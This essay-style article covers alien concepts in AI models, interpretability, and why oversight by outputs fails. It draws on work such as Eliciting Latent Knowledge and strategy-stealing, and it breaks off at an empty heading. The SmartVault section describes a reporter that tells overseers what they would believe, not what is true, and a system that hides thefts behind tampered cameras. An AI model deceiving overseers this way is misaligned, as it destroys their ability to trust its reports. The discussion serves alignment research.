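# Alien concepts in AI models as an obstacle to interpretability and to oversight by outputs

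## Two ways to oversee a model that knows more than its overseers

An alien concept is one that an AI model uses and no person currently has. AI safety researchers worry about alien concepts because people usually judge whether a model is safe by looking at what it says and does, and a model's answers may never reveal something important that it represents in terms nobody shares. Many researchers conclude that people should also use interpretability, the study of what a model represents internally and how its computation works. But a person who finds an alien concept inside a model may understand the model no better than before, and researchers disagree about whether interpretability avoids the problem.

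"Overseer" here means the person or team who must judge whether a model is safe, together with any tools and AI help they have.

### How a model comes to have concepts that nobody chose

Fitting a straight line to data is a simple example of training. The fitting procedure picks the numbers a and b in y = ax + b that make the errors smallest. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a much longer formula with billions of such numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. It then measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps a great many times. For a language model, the error mostly measures how badly the network predicts the next word of a text.

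Developers choose the general shape of the formula, the data and the measure of error, but not what any weight stands for. If a network tracks whether a sentence is sarcastic, it does so because tracking sarcasm lowered the error, not because a programmer wrote code for it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, states that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

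As a trained network processes an input, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The weights stay fixed after training, but these intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input. Anyone with full access to the model can record all the activations. But they have no labels, so a reader looking at a list of several thousand decimals cannot tell which of them, if any, have to do with sarcasm, for example.

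A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one fact from the activations. Suppose she wants to know whether a network registers that a sentence is in the past tense. She collects a few thousand sentences, marks each one as past or not, runs them through the network and saves the activations h at some layer. Then she fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

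comes out near 1 for the past-tense sentences and near 0 for the rest. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) If the probe also works on fresh sentences, the activations carry the information. Whether the network uses it is a further matter, which she can test by altering the activations and watching the output. Notice that she had to label the examples, so she had to have the concept of past tense before she began.

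### Judging by outputs and judging by internals

Output-based oversight means judging or training a model only by the text it produces and the actions it takes. Sometimes people rate single answers, but more often they compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that score well. The score depends only on the request and the text of the answer, so two models that give the same answer to the same request get the same score, even if their internal computations differ.

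Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and overseers can read that too. It may reveal a plan that is missing from the final answer. But the written reasoning is also an output, and it may omit some of what the model's computation relied on. Information that no words exist for is likely to be left out.

Overseers also see only a sample of a model's outputs, which limits oversight by outputs whether or not the model's concepts are alien. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* against assuming that a model's average error is low because its error was low on 100 random inputs. A catastrophic behaviour may be so rare that it never appears in testing.

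Oversight by internals starts from a model's weights and activations, using tools such as probes or altering activations to see what changes. ARC's researchers have a more ambitious aim, which is to work out from the weights how often a model would fail catastrophically, even before any failure has appeared. So far they can do something similar for simple networks, with an algorithm that estimates the average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The ARC researcher admits that the next step, finding and using the structure that training has put into a real model, rests on many half-baked thoughts.

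### What a model can know and not report

Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not report. A model "knows" something in this sense if the information is present in its computation and affects its output, whether or not the model is conscious.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed the problem under the name "inaccessible information", and Alex Flint restated it in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). In one of Christiano's examples, what a person sees on a computer screen is accessible, but whether an attacker has compromised the computer may not be. In another, what Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking is not.

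Developers can train a model to predict what the screen will show because they can later compare its predictions with what appears. A model that predicts well may also learn to track whether hostile software is running, since that affects what appears later. But a competent intruder leaves the screen looking normal, so the developers have no record of whether an intrusion occurred to check the model's answers against, and training never specifically rewards the model for reporting one. Similarly, a detailed representation of Alice's mood and intentions helps a model predict her words. Describing that representation so that a listener could understand it takes extra machinery, and training the model to predict her words doesn't reward it for developing that machinery.

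A model that learns to give correct answers where people can check them may also give correct answers where they cannot. For example, a model that learns to forecast the next hour and the next day may also learn to forecast the next month. Relying on this is risky, because people have trouble telling whether the answers they cannot check are right.

Training a model to explain its predictions can produce explanations that are plausible but false. Flint illustrates this with a story about a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and its forecasts are excellent. They want to know why the planets move as they do, so they train it to write an explanation with each forecast. They can check the forecasts against the sky, but they can score the explanations only for being short and plausible, because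 nobody knows the true law. The training therefore rewards explanations that people find plausible, whether or not they are true. (The SmartVault case, a thought experiment about a diamond monitored by cameras, illustrates the same difficulty.) Flint concludes that people have to look inside a model and see how it works to tell whether it is honest or merely convincing.

One commenter on Flint's reply doubted that the network would have discovered Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the stars without them, so accurate forecasts need not depend on anything like gravity. This seems right, and it makes the overseers' task harder. If the network forecasts by a method no person has devised, people who search it for gravity will find nothing and will have to work out the unfamiliar method instead.

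The planets example differs from the screen and Alice examples because the people in Flint's story have no concept of universal gravitation, so they cannot even ask the question. In the other two, people know what a compromised computer or a mood is and lack only a way to check.

### Why the cost of oversight matters

A cautious developer could avoid this problem by not building models that nobody understands, but other developers might still build them, and their systems may then be the most capable. Some researchers, including Christiano, therefore look for a competitive method that would work on any model training might produce, whatever concepts it contains. A safe training method is competitive if it costs little more and performs little worse than an unsafe one. Under a strict version of this requirement, the share of resources spent on safety must shrink towards zero as models grow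 more powerful. Christiano asks only for "a manageable alignment tax", where the tax is the extra cost of making a model safe. If the safe method is expensive, the most efficient systems will tend to come from whoever accepts the most risk, and preventing that would take agreement among companies and among states. A method that works only on models with human-like concepts also fails the requirement, unless developers can ensure at no great cost that training produces such models.

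Flint suggested that people might be able to design AI from principles they understand, as they do aeroplanes and microwave ovens. Machine learning is unusual in instead searching blindly for something that scores well. Christiano replied in the comments that search was badly outperforming design in AI, although he thought AI systems might one day do the designing themselves. Another commenter doubted that design would remove the problem. If people built a system whose every part they understood and then had it read a book, anything new it learned would be something its designers had not put there. Flint largely accepted this and reserved design for the basic architecture.

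Competition also matters over a longer period, where the central idea is the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which some AI systems pursue goals that people do not share. The assumption is that whatever such a system might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. "Stealing" means adopting the same strategy. The influence people gain has to be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it.

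If the assumption holds, an argument from symmetry is reassuring. Suppose people form 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as a single unaligned AI. Each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people should hold roughly 99 percent of the total. Critics object that this reasoning treats the total as fixed, when a technological race can leave everyone worse off.

Even with a fixed total, knowledge that people cannot read from their model can break the symmetry, because people can adopt a strategy only if they can recognise that it is good for them. Suppose a rival's model has learned which technologies will prove valuable, or which computers an attacker secretly controls, and plans with this knowledge directly. The people's own model may have learned the same things, but if it cannot report them reliably, its owners cannot tell which plan would leave them in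 a good position and have to choose by whatever they can measure. A company run entirely on easily measured numbers would similarly let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither loss would show in the numbers. The rival system's task is also easier, because it is dangerous if any long-term goal can be made measurable, whereas people specifically need a sound judgement of how well things are going for them.

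Wei Dai commented on Christiano's essay that people may fail to steal an unaligned AI's strategies because they don't understand them, if the strategies are complex or subtle. He thought it better to treat strategy-stealing as a goal than as an assumption. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for use in arguments, and agreed that the goal would benefit from a better name.

Participants in the same discussion distinguished understanding a plan from evaluating it. A person understands a plan when she grasps the reasons for it herself, perhaps after an AI has tutored her. She evaluates it when she takes part in a procedure, perhaps with AI assistants, that returns a score, and she may do this without grasping the reasons. If a trustworthy evaluation is enough, people might be able to adopt good strategies without learning the concepts behind them. That condition is very uncertain,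 because the evaluation has to pick up information that the people cannot read.

### The disputed case

A model's concept may be shared by people or alien to them, and an overseer may see only the model's outputs or also its internals, which gives four cases. Concepts can be more or less alien, and people could probably learn some of the alien ones.

| | Overseer sees outputs only | Overseer sees internals |
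|---|---|---|
| **Shared concept** | People can ask the question ("Has someone compromised this computer?") but may be unable to tell a true answer from a believable one. | People can label examples where they know the truth, train a probe on the activations, and test it on new cases. |
| **Alien concept** | People do not know what to ask, and may not recognise a true answer if they get one. | The information is in the activations, but nobody has a label for it. |

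The dispute is over the cell "alien concept, internals visible". Pessimists hold that the people in Flint's story would gain little from seeing every activation in their network, because they would fail to recognise the law of gravity in a list of numbers for the same reason they fail to recognise it in a written explanation. Their opponents answer that the activations contain information missing from the outputs, and that overseers might learn the concept from this information or use the information without learning the concept.

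## What it means for a concept to have no human counterpart

The people in Flint's story have no concept of gravity, but they could acquire one, as Newton's contemporaries did. It is harder to say whether a model could have a concept that nobody could ever acquire. A pessimist about interpretability needs to say which kind of concept he means, because patience and good teaching might help only if people are able to acquire it.

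### Machine concepts and human concepts as sets

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sets to distinguish the concepts a machine shares with a human from those it doesn't. (Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it.) Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine has, and C_H the set a human interpreter has. The overlap, C_M ∩ C_H, contains the concepts they share, and the difference, C_M \ C_H, contains those the machine has and the human lacks. If C_M is contained in C_H, the difference is empty, and the interpreter can immediately understand every concept the machine computes with.

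People can come to understand some concepts in C_M \ C_H with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use C_A for the rest, which they describe as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. C_A may be a small part of C_M \ C_H, or it may be empty.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the word "alien" for C_A. Here it covers every model concept outside C_H, the set of concepts that at least one person now has, so an alien concept may be either learnable or untranslatable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe certain chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. The philosopher Matti Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another only if it has extra kinds of structure, so a thousand unfamiliar nouns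 would not be enough. Two authors who seem to disagree about whether models have alien concepts may mean different things by the word.

The sets also make concepts look more clear-cut than they are. Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even in the concepts people and models seem to share. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network. OpenAI researchers found that it tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the label suggests a human concept, when the unit represents a machine concept that partly overlaps with it. If shared concepts must be identical, the overlap between the sets may be almost empty and nearly everything in a model alien. The distinction is therefore useful only if small differences are allowed, and how much difference an overseer can tolerate depends on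 what she wants to use the concept for.

To determine whether a model has a concept at all, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The criteria specify when activations h(x) represent a property Z of the input x, such as "this sentence is in the past tense".

- **Information.** The activations carry enough information about Z for a probe to read it. Formally, the mutual information I(h(x); Z) is high.
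- **Use.** Removing that information from the activations makes the model worse at tasks that depend on tense.
- **Misrepresentation.** Copying in the relevant activations from a past-tense sentence makes the model more likely to treat a present-tense sentence as past. A pattern that could never be wrong about tense would not represent it.

Like any probe, all three tests require a researcher to pick out Z first. If nobody has the concept, nobody can say which mistakes the copied activations should cause. A researcher can still delete some pattern and see the model's performance fall, which shows that the model uses the pattern for something. A model could therefore have an alien concept by these criteria even though nobody could run the tests that would confirm it.

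### Four reasons a concept may be hard to recognise

A person who cannot interpret a pattern of activations may be in any of four situations, only two of which involve an alien concept.

**The concept may be familiar but encoded in a way that is hard to read.** Networks generally spread each concept over many activations and use each activation for many concepts, so an ordinary notion such as "dog" may be unrecognisable in the raw numbers. Researchers often try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. These items are usually easier to interpret than the activations, but the method assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time and that they combine by addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that no method can separate concepts in general without some such assumption about the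 data. Where the assumption is false, a familiar concept can stay scrambled and look just like an untranslatable one, so an uninterpretable pattern is weak evidence of an alien concept.

**People may have the concept but no word for it.** Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly the warmth and cosiness of good company. English speakers have no noun for it, but they have enjoyed such evenings and could tell which evenings had this quality. A missing word makes it harder for researchers to label what they find, but the concept still belongs to C_H.

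**People may lack a concept but be able to learn it.** Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs. It reports a single crucial factor and points to some instances of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that doctors had never detected. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that investigators would hardly know what sort of thing to look for. Even then, they would know that some things fall into the category, and they might learn it from enough examples, as chess grandmasters have learned some of the chess program AlphaZero's concepts.

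How learnable a concept is depends on the learner. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a student, even with help, can learn only what is close to what she already knows. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. Humans are capable of understanding the explanation, but this audience lacks the centuries of intermediate steps. An overseer with a month to decide whether to release a model could be in a similar position.

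The essay also describes concepts that make sense only if you know their purpose. A chess pawn is a piece of wood, but someone who studied the wood closely without knowing about chess would never arrive at the concept of a pawn. If a model forms a concept for a task that people have not thought of, examples alone may not be enough to teach them the concept, because they would have to discover the task too.

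**People may be unable to learn the concept at all.** Cappelen and Dever offer a possible example, a mapmaking system that is allowed to redesign its own methods. It moves to projections that people find less and less natural, then merges spatial, temporal and political relations into one scheme, until people no longer recognise the results as maps. The example suggests that some concepts may be unlearnable, but it doesn't show that a determined student with good teachers would fail to learn them. Clear examples are hard to find because any concept that a writer could fully explain to her readers would be learnable, so the case for untranslatable concepts has to rest on general arguments.

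### Three tests of the definition

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction. Eklund restates the definition in *AI and Alien Languages*: a thing is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

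Anyone who has followed the definition of grue has the concept, because it combines familiar ones. It seems alien because people have no inclination to sort stones that way. Its apparent complexity also depends on which concepts one starts with. Goodman added a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not. A person who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not", and would presumably find green the contrived one. So a model's concept may be simple in the model's own terms even if its English description is messy.

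The main danger a grue-like concept poses to an overseer is that she will mistake it for a familiar one. Suppose a network that reads chest X-rays tracks "shows pneumonia, or came from the portable scanner", and every portable scan in her test set comes from a patient with pneumonia. Her probe for pneumonia will score perfectly on that set, but it will start to fail once the hospital uses the portable scanner for everybody.

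Eklund adds that some grue-like concepts may be so strange that people could not learn them in practice. He still doesn't call them alien, because they are ordinary predicates that apply to odd collections of things. This makes sense if the aim is a general theory of meaning, but an overseer has more reason to care whether she can learn a concept than what grammatical category it belongs to.

Image classifiers provide a real example. A change to a picture that is too faint for people to notice can make a classifier call a dog a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether such changes carry information about the labels. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the picture with that class. To a person, most of these pictures looked mislabeled.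 The researchers trained a new network on them and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures from a standard collection with ten classes. It got about 63 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The network must have learned patterns from the faint alterations that also occur in ordinary pictures.

People cannot see these patterns, but that may be a limit of eyesight rather than understanding. They cannot see the ultraviolet markings on flowers either, yet they have a concept of them. The image patterns are more puzzling because nobody can say much about what they are, except that networks respond to them.

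Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, asked whether the patterns that adversarial examples exploit are real regularities that scientists could investigate or artefacts of the way deep networks process images, as a lens flare is an artefact of a camera. Later evidence leans towards artefacts, at least for these patterns. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture, and concluded that they are more like shortcuts tied to one kind of training. An alien concept therefore need not contain any deep insight into the world, but an overseer still has to worry about it because even a worthless shortcut can determine what a model does.

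A third test is a concept whose definition runs to a million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to finish it. Length alone does not put the concept out of reach, since students of medicine or law read far more. It matters more whether the definition can be compressed. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a person understands a set of observations if she has a shorter account from which she could reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that not every compression helps, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. If the definition is like a mathematics course, each chapter gives the reader an idea that she can treat as a single unit in the next, and by the end she may be able to hold the whole concept in mind. She could not do this with a list of unrelated exceptions, which she would have to look up each time.

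A person has a concept if she can apply it to new cases and reason with it, for instance by working out what follows from it, without going through a full recipe each time. Being able to tell, given time, whether the concept applies to any particular case is not enough. If it were, no model could have an untranslatable concept, because a model's weights are a complete recipe for everything it computes, and a person with enough time and paper could carry out that recipe by hand. By this standard, the person who has to look things up in the list of exceptions does not have the concept.

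Hewitt and colleagues make a related point against critics who think existing words are enough to explain any model. They grant that people may already have the words to describe any concept, if at great length. But people who had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one would communicate badly, and could not go on to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

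The best-known argument that concepts cannot be radically alien comes from Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson attacked the view that different groups might organise the world by systems of concepts so different that nothing in one translates into the other. He held that having a conceptual scheme goes along with having a language, so two schemes differ only if translation between their languages fails. He then asked what could show that a wholly untranslatable activity was a language at all.

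Davidson finds the usual defences of the idea unhelpful, whether they say that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and not the things inside. Organising requires separate items, and if a language picks out the same items as ours, we can translate it to that extent. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

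Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence s, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p translates s into the language of the person stating the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. If he is right, nobody can make sense of the idea of a true but untranslatable language.

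A model trained on human writing is unlikely to be a case of total failure of translation, so Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more relevant. Suppose your companion watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. You can decide only because you assume he is right about most other things. An interpreter has to assume broad agreement before she can identify any disagreement, and she has no principle for deciding whether a remaining difference lies in people's beliefs or in their concepts. Davidson infers that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts "radically different from our own".

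But Davidson explicitly allows for smaller differences. One language may contain a predicate that has no match in another, and people can make sense of such a gap when it is local enough and translation is going well around it. A model that shares most human concepts but also has some that people lack fits this description fairly closely. Davidson's argument therefore does not rule out alien concepts. It also doesn't show that some are unlearnable, because it concerns whether the two languages match as they stand. People can extend their language, as physicists did when relativity theory gave them a new notion of simultaneity.

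Cappelen and Dever give two replies to the Davidsonian claim that Davidson's method of interpretation will always produce some translation. The first is that interpreters might recognise that a system was sorting objects intelligently but find that none of their own categories sorted them the same way. This hardly refutes the claim, since Davidson accepts that this can happen in local cases. The second reply, which goes deeper, is that the method works by attributing beliefs and desires to a speaker, and an AI system may have neither, in which case the method cannot start. A Davidsonian could answer that such a system has no concepts at all, and therefore no alien ones.

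Cappelen and Dever recognise that anyone who credits a system with contents that people cannot recognise must explain why these are contents and not merely patterns. They imagine a man called Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing and explains that quartz crystals in certain places give rocks their meanings. Nobody should believe him. They propose looking at what contents are for. If an AI system had the job of guiding the economy, and its internal states made good sense as probabilities over strategies in certain games, people could treat those probabilities as its contents, provided this helped explain how well the system did its job.

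They conclude only that AI systems *could* have alien contents, and they call much of the discussion exploratory. Eklund notes that one could resist even this conclusion, because it might just be convenient to speak as if AI systems had contents, as people sometimes do with simpler machines. This objection matters less for oversight than for philosophy. If an internal pattern determines whether a model sabotages its owners' computers, the overseer needs to understand that pattern even if a philosopher would deny that it means anything.

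Eklund believes that alien languages, in his structural sense, are possible. A review of his book *Alien Structure* (2024) reports that his argument amounts to "Why not?", since it would be a remarkable coincidence if every possible language resembled those that people already know. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that such languages are impossible, but it isn't evidence of what actual networks contain. In his paper on AI, he speculates that if people learn language with the help of innate structures specific to language, while deep learning relies on general learning methods, then a language that an AI system developed on its own might be built quite differently from any human one. He stresses how uncertain this is, and sees no reason why a general learner couldn't learn a human language with its structure intact.

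### Whether people could understand anything a machine can

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, so they could eventually understand any explanation that another being could. He compares this with the universality of computers. A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory. If brains are computers too, a superior intelligence would differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with patience, notebooks and machines.

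Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Computational universality means that a person could carry out a model's calculations. The person who looks up a million words of exceptions can do that too, but she does not understand the concept. Deutsch must also claim that whatever a mind can explain to itself, it can explain to any other mind of the right kind. That may be true, but it does not follow from facts about computers.

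Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which builds on Deutsch, concerns any intelligence that has explanations of the world built into its workings and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to how such an intelligence behaves, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with memory aids, tools and well-made explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability depends on some version of the principle, and that a convincing case against the weak form should lead its practitioners to consider working on something else. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that either form is true, and call on other researchers to state it precisely and then prove or refute it.

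Much of that work concerns the phrase "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend it as a counterpart to the complexity classes that computer scientists use to group problems by difficulty, but they leave its definition to others. Without a definition, the principle is hard to assess. For example, it would be trivially true if the class contained only intelligences simple enough for people to understand.

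The gap between the strong and weak forms matters a great deal for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one might measure "most" by how much of the variation in a model's behaviour people can explain. A catastrophic behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would barely affect this measure, so the weak principle could hold for a model even if nobody understood the concept that triggers the catastrophe. An untranslatable concept that makes no difference to anything important, however, would not violate the strong principle or concern the overseer.

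Colin McGinn, a philosopher of mind, defends the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason to assume that human minds can grasp everything, or that a property is less real because they can't grasp it. His main example is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He argues that people can't discover this property through introspection, because it gives them access to consciousness but not to the brain, or by observing the brain, because they can't observe consciousness there.

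That argument does not apply to neural networks, because researchers can inspect and alter every number in them. The comparison with animals still applies, but an optimist could reply that people, unlike rats and monkeys, have language, write things down, and deliberately build new concepts out of old ones. These abilities may be enough for a mind to keep extending itself indefinitely. Nobody has shown that they are, but nobody has produced a concept that is clearly beyond human reach either.

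An overseer can leave much of this unsettled. The people in Deutsch's argument have unlimited time, but she has only until her company plans to release the model, so for her a concept that would take people fifty years to learn is about as bad as one they could never learn.

### What remains when translation fails

Cappelen and Dever think people could deal with a system that has alien contents even if they could not translate them, and they describe two ways to do this. The first, which they call bridging, pairs the alien concept with a human one that is close enough. A verbal description of a painting, for example, leaves out much of what the painting shows but captures part of it. Sometimes a bridge is possible without any overlap in meaning. On one philosophical view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" gets the meaning slightly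 wrong but still understands the speaker well enough to help.

The second way is integration, in which people take the concept into their own language. Suppose a red light on the machine flashes whenever the machine detects a certain feature. People could define a new word, "gloobish", as "has the feature that makes the red light flash". Cappelen and Dever think this achieves too little, because people could already do as much by pointing at the machine. They would prefer "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, much as a city dweller who cannot recognise elms can still use "elm" to refer to them because she relies on people who can. They doubt that people can rely on machines in this way, since the speaker may have to treat the other party as knowing more than she does, and an AI system may not know things in the relevant sense. Even if they could, an overseer might correctly call a plan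 gloobish without having any idea whether she ought to stop it.

Bridging looks more promising for her purposes, and Cappelen and Dever apply it to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not injure a human being. A system with no concept of injury cannot follow the rule as written. They suggest looking for a concept in the system that depends on facts about human flourishing, and restating the rule in terms of that concept. The overseer would then have to find the situations in which the substitute does not match real injury, and as with the portable scanner, her tests may not include them.

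## Why alien concepts defeat oversight by outputs

An overseer can test a model's answers only when she has some way to learn the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a training method that would make a model report what it knows even when nobody can check, and they find a way each simple method could fail. Their main example is an ordinary question, whether a diamond is still in a room.

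### The vault and its camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates its many sensors and moving parts because the useful combinations are too complicated for a person to work out. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People cannot follow most of the action sequences, but they can watch a predicted video and judge whether it looks good. Developers train another model to predict these judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

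A video of the diamond sitting on its pedestal gets a high rating. The system can produce such a video by locking the thief out, but also by letting the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake or by feeding the camera an old picture. Because the ratings don't distinguish between these plans, a search based on them doesn't favor the honest one.

More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor at once and the owners would constantly have to compete with their own security system. They would rather use what the predictor already represents. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, its computation must somehow take account of what the thief did to the camera, and this information is called latent knowledge. If the owners could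 get a true answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, since people can follow its plans and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will still give true answers when a much stronger AI runs the vault. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

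The reporter has access to the activations, but the people training it do not look at how it uses them. They reward it only for its answers, so this is still oversight by outputs.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the training could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, and a probability for each value of a variable given the variables it depends on. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". Instead of that variable, the predictor's net might have one for each point in space, recording what is at that point.

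One possible reporter is the direct translator, which maps the predictor's variables onto the person's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and checks whether the diamond is inside the vault. Another is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, predicts what a person would believe on seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
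|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, and the camera shows the diamond | There | There | There |
| Clumsy theft, and the camera shows an empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Concealed theft, and the camera shows the diamond | There (mistaken) | Gone | There |

If the training set contains only cases like those in the top two rows, both reporters get identical scores, so training on the labels does not favour the honest one. If the set also includes a few concealed thefts, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces the person's mistakes.

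Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with the labelling mistakes by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, by training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, or by rechecking the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. They worry more about the tie, because it remains even when every label is correct.

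If a training method fails on a model that reasons with a simple Bayes net, there is no obvious reason to expect it to work on real networks, whose reasoning is messier. The authors suspect that this messiness would make honest reporting harder.

### A theft that looks like no theft

The difference between the reporters can also be written in symbols. Let S be the set of histories of the world that a person can describe, P(s) the probability she gives to history s before seeing anything, and O(s) what she would see if s were true. The model has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. Both the person and the model receive the same evidence ω, which here means the actions and the video. Let Answer(q, p) be the right answer to question q for someone whose beliefs are the probability distribution p over S. Then:

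human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The function c translates a history in the model's terms into the matching history in the person's terms. The human simulator does not use c, or anything else in the model's picture of the world beyond the evidence ω. In effect it uses a different translation, c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)), which gives what a person would infer from the observations that s′ produces.

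Suppose the person thinks a theft is 50 percent likely, and that 1 percent of thefts leave a convincing picture of the diamond on the camera. If there is no theft, the camera always shows the diamond. When she sees the diamond, she should reason as follows:

P(no theft | picture of diamond) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.01) = 0.50 / 0.505 ≈ 0.99

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and the camera is showing a recording. The model's variables represent both facts. The direct translator applies c, gets "theft, with a convincing picture", and answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator keeps only the picture, does the calculation above, and answers with 99 percent confidence that the diamond is there. If the person then asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, it puts the chance at about 1 percent. Further questions do not expose the human simulator, because it always gives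 the answer she would have reached herself.

Her reasoning is sound given what she knows about thieves, but the 99 percent depends on thieves rarely managing to conceal a theft. If a more capable planner could conceal half of all thefts, the diamond would be there in only 0.50 / 0.75, or two thirds, of the cases where the camera shows it. Someone who still assumed that 1 percent of thefts are concealed would still be 99 percent confident. The SmartVault makes this worse because it searches for plans that produce a good picture, so it will find concealed thefts more often than chance would.

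Which reporter would training find? The human simulator has to contain a person's whole way of reasoning about the world, while the direct translator only has to contain c. If the model's variables are much like the person's, c may be short and the honest reporter may be the simpler of the two. If they are very different, c may be enormously complicated. The risk of getting the human simulator therefore grows as the model's concepts become more alien. A predictor trained on human data may also have a detailed model of how people think already, which the human simulator could borrow. (Developers could try to penalise the simulator for features of its internal computation, such as its length or running time.)

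Even a perfect direct translator leaves things out. If the model keeps track of bacteria and the person has never heard of them, the translator can report that Alice is ill but has to omit the bacteria, so her illness will look like bad luck to the person. The method aims only at narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers to unambiguous questions that people can already ask.

### Better labels and how they run out

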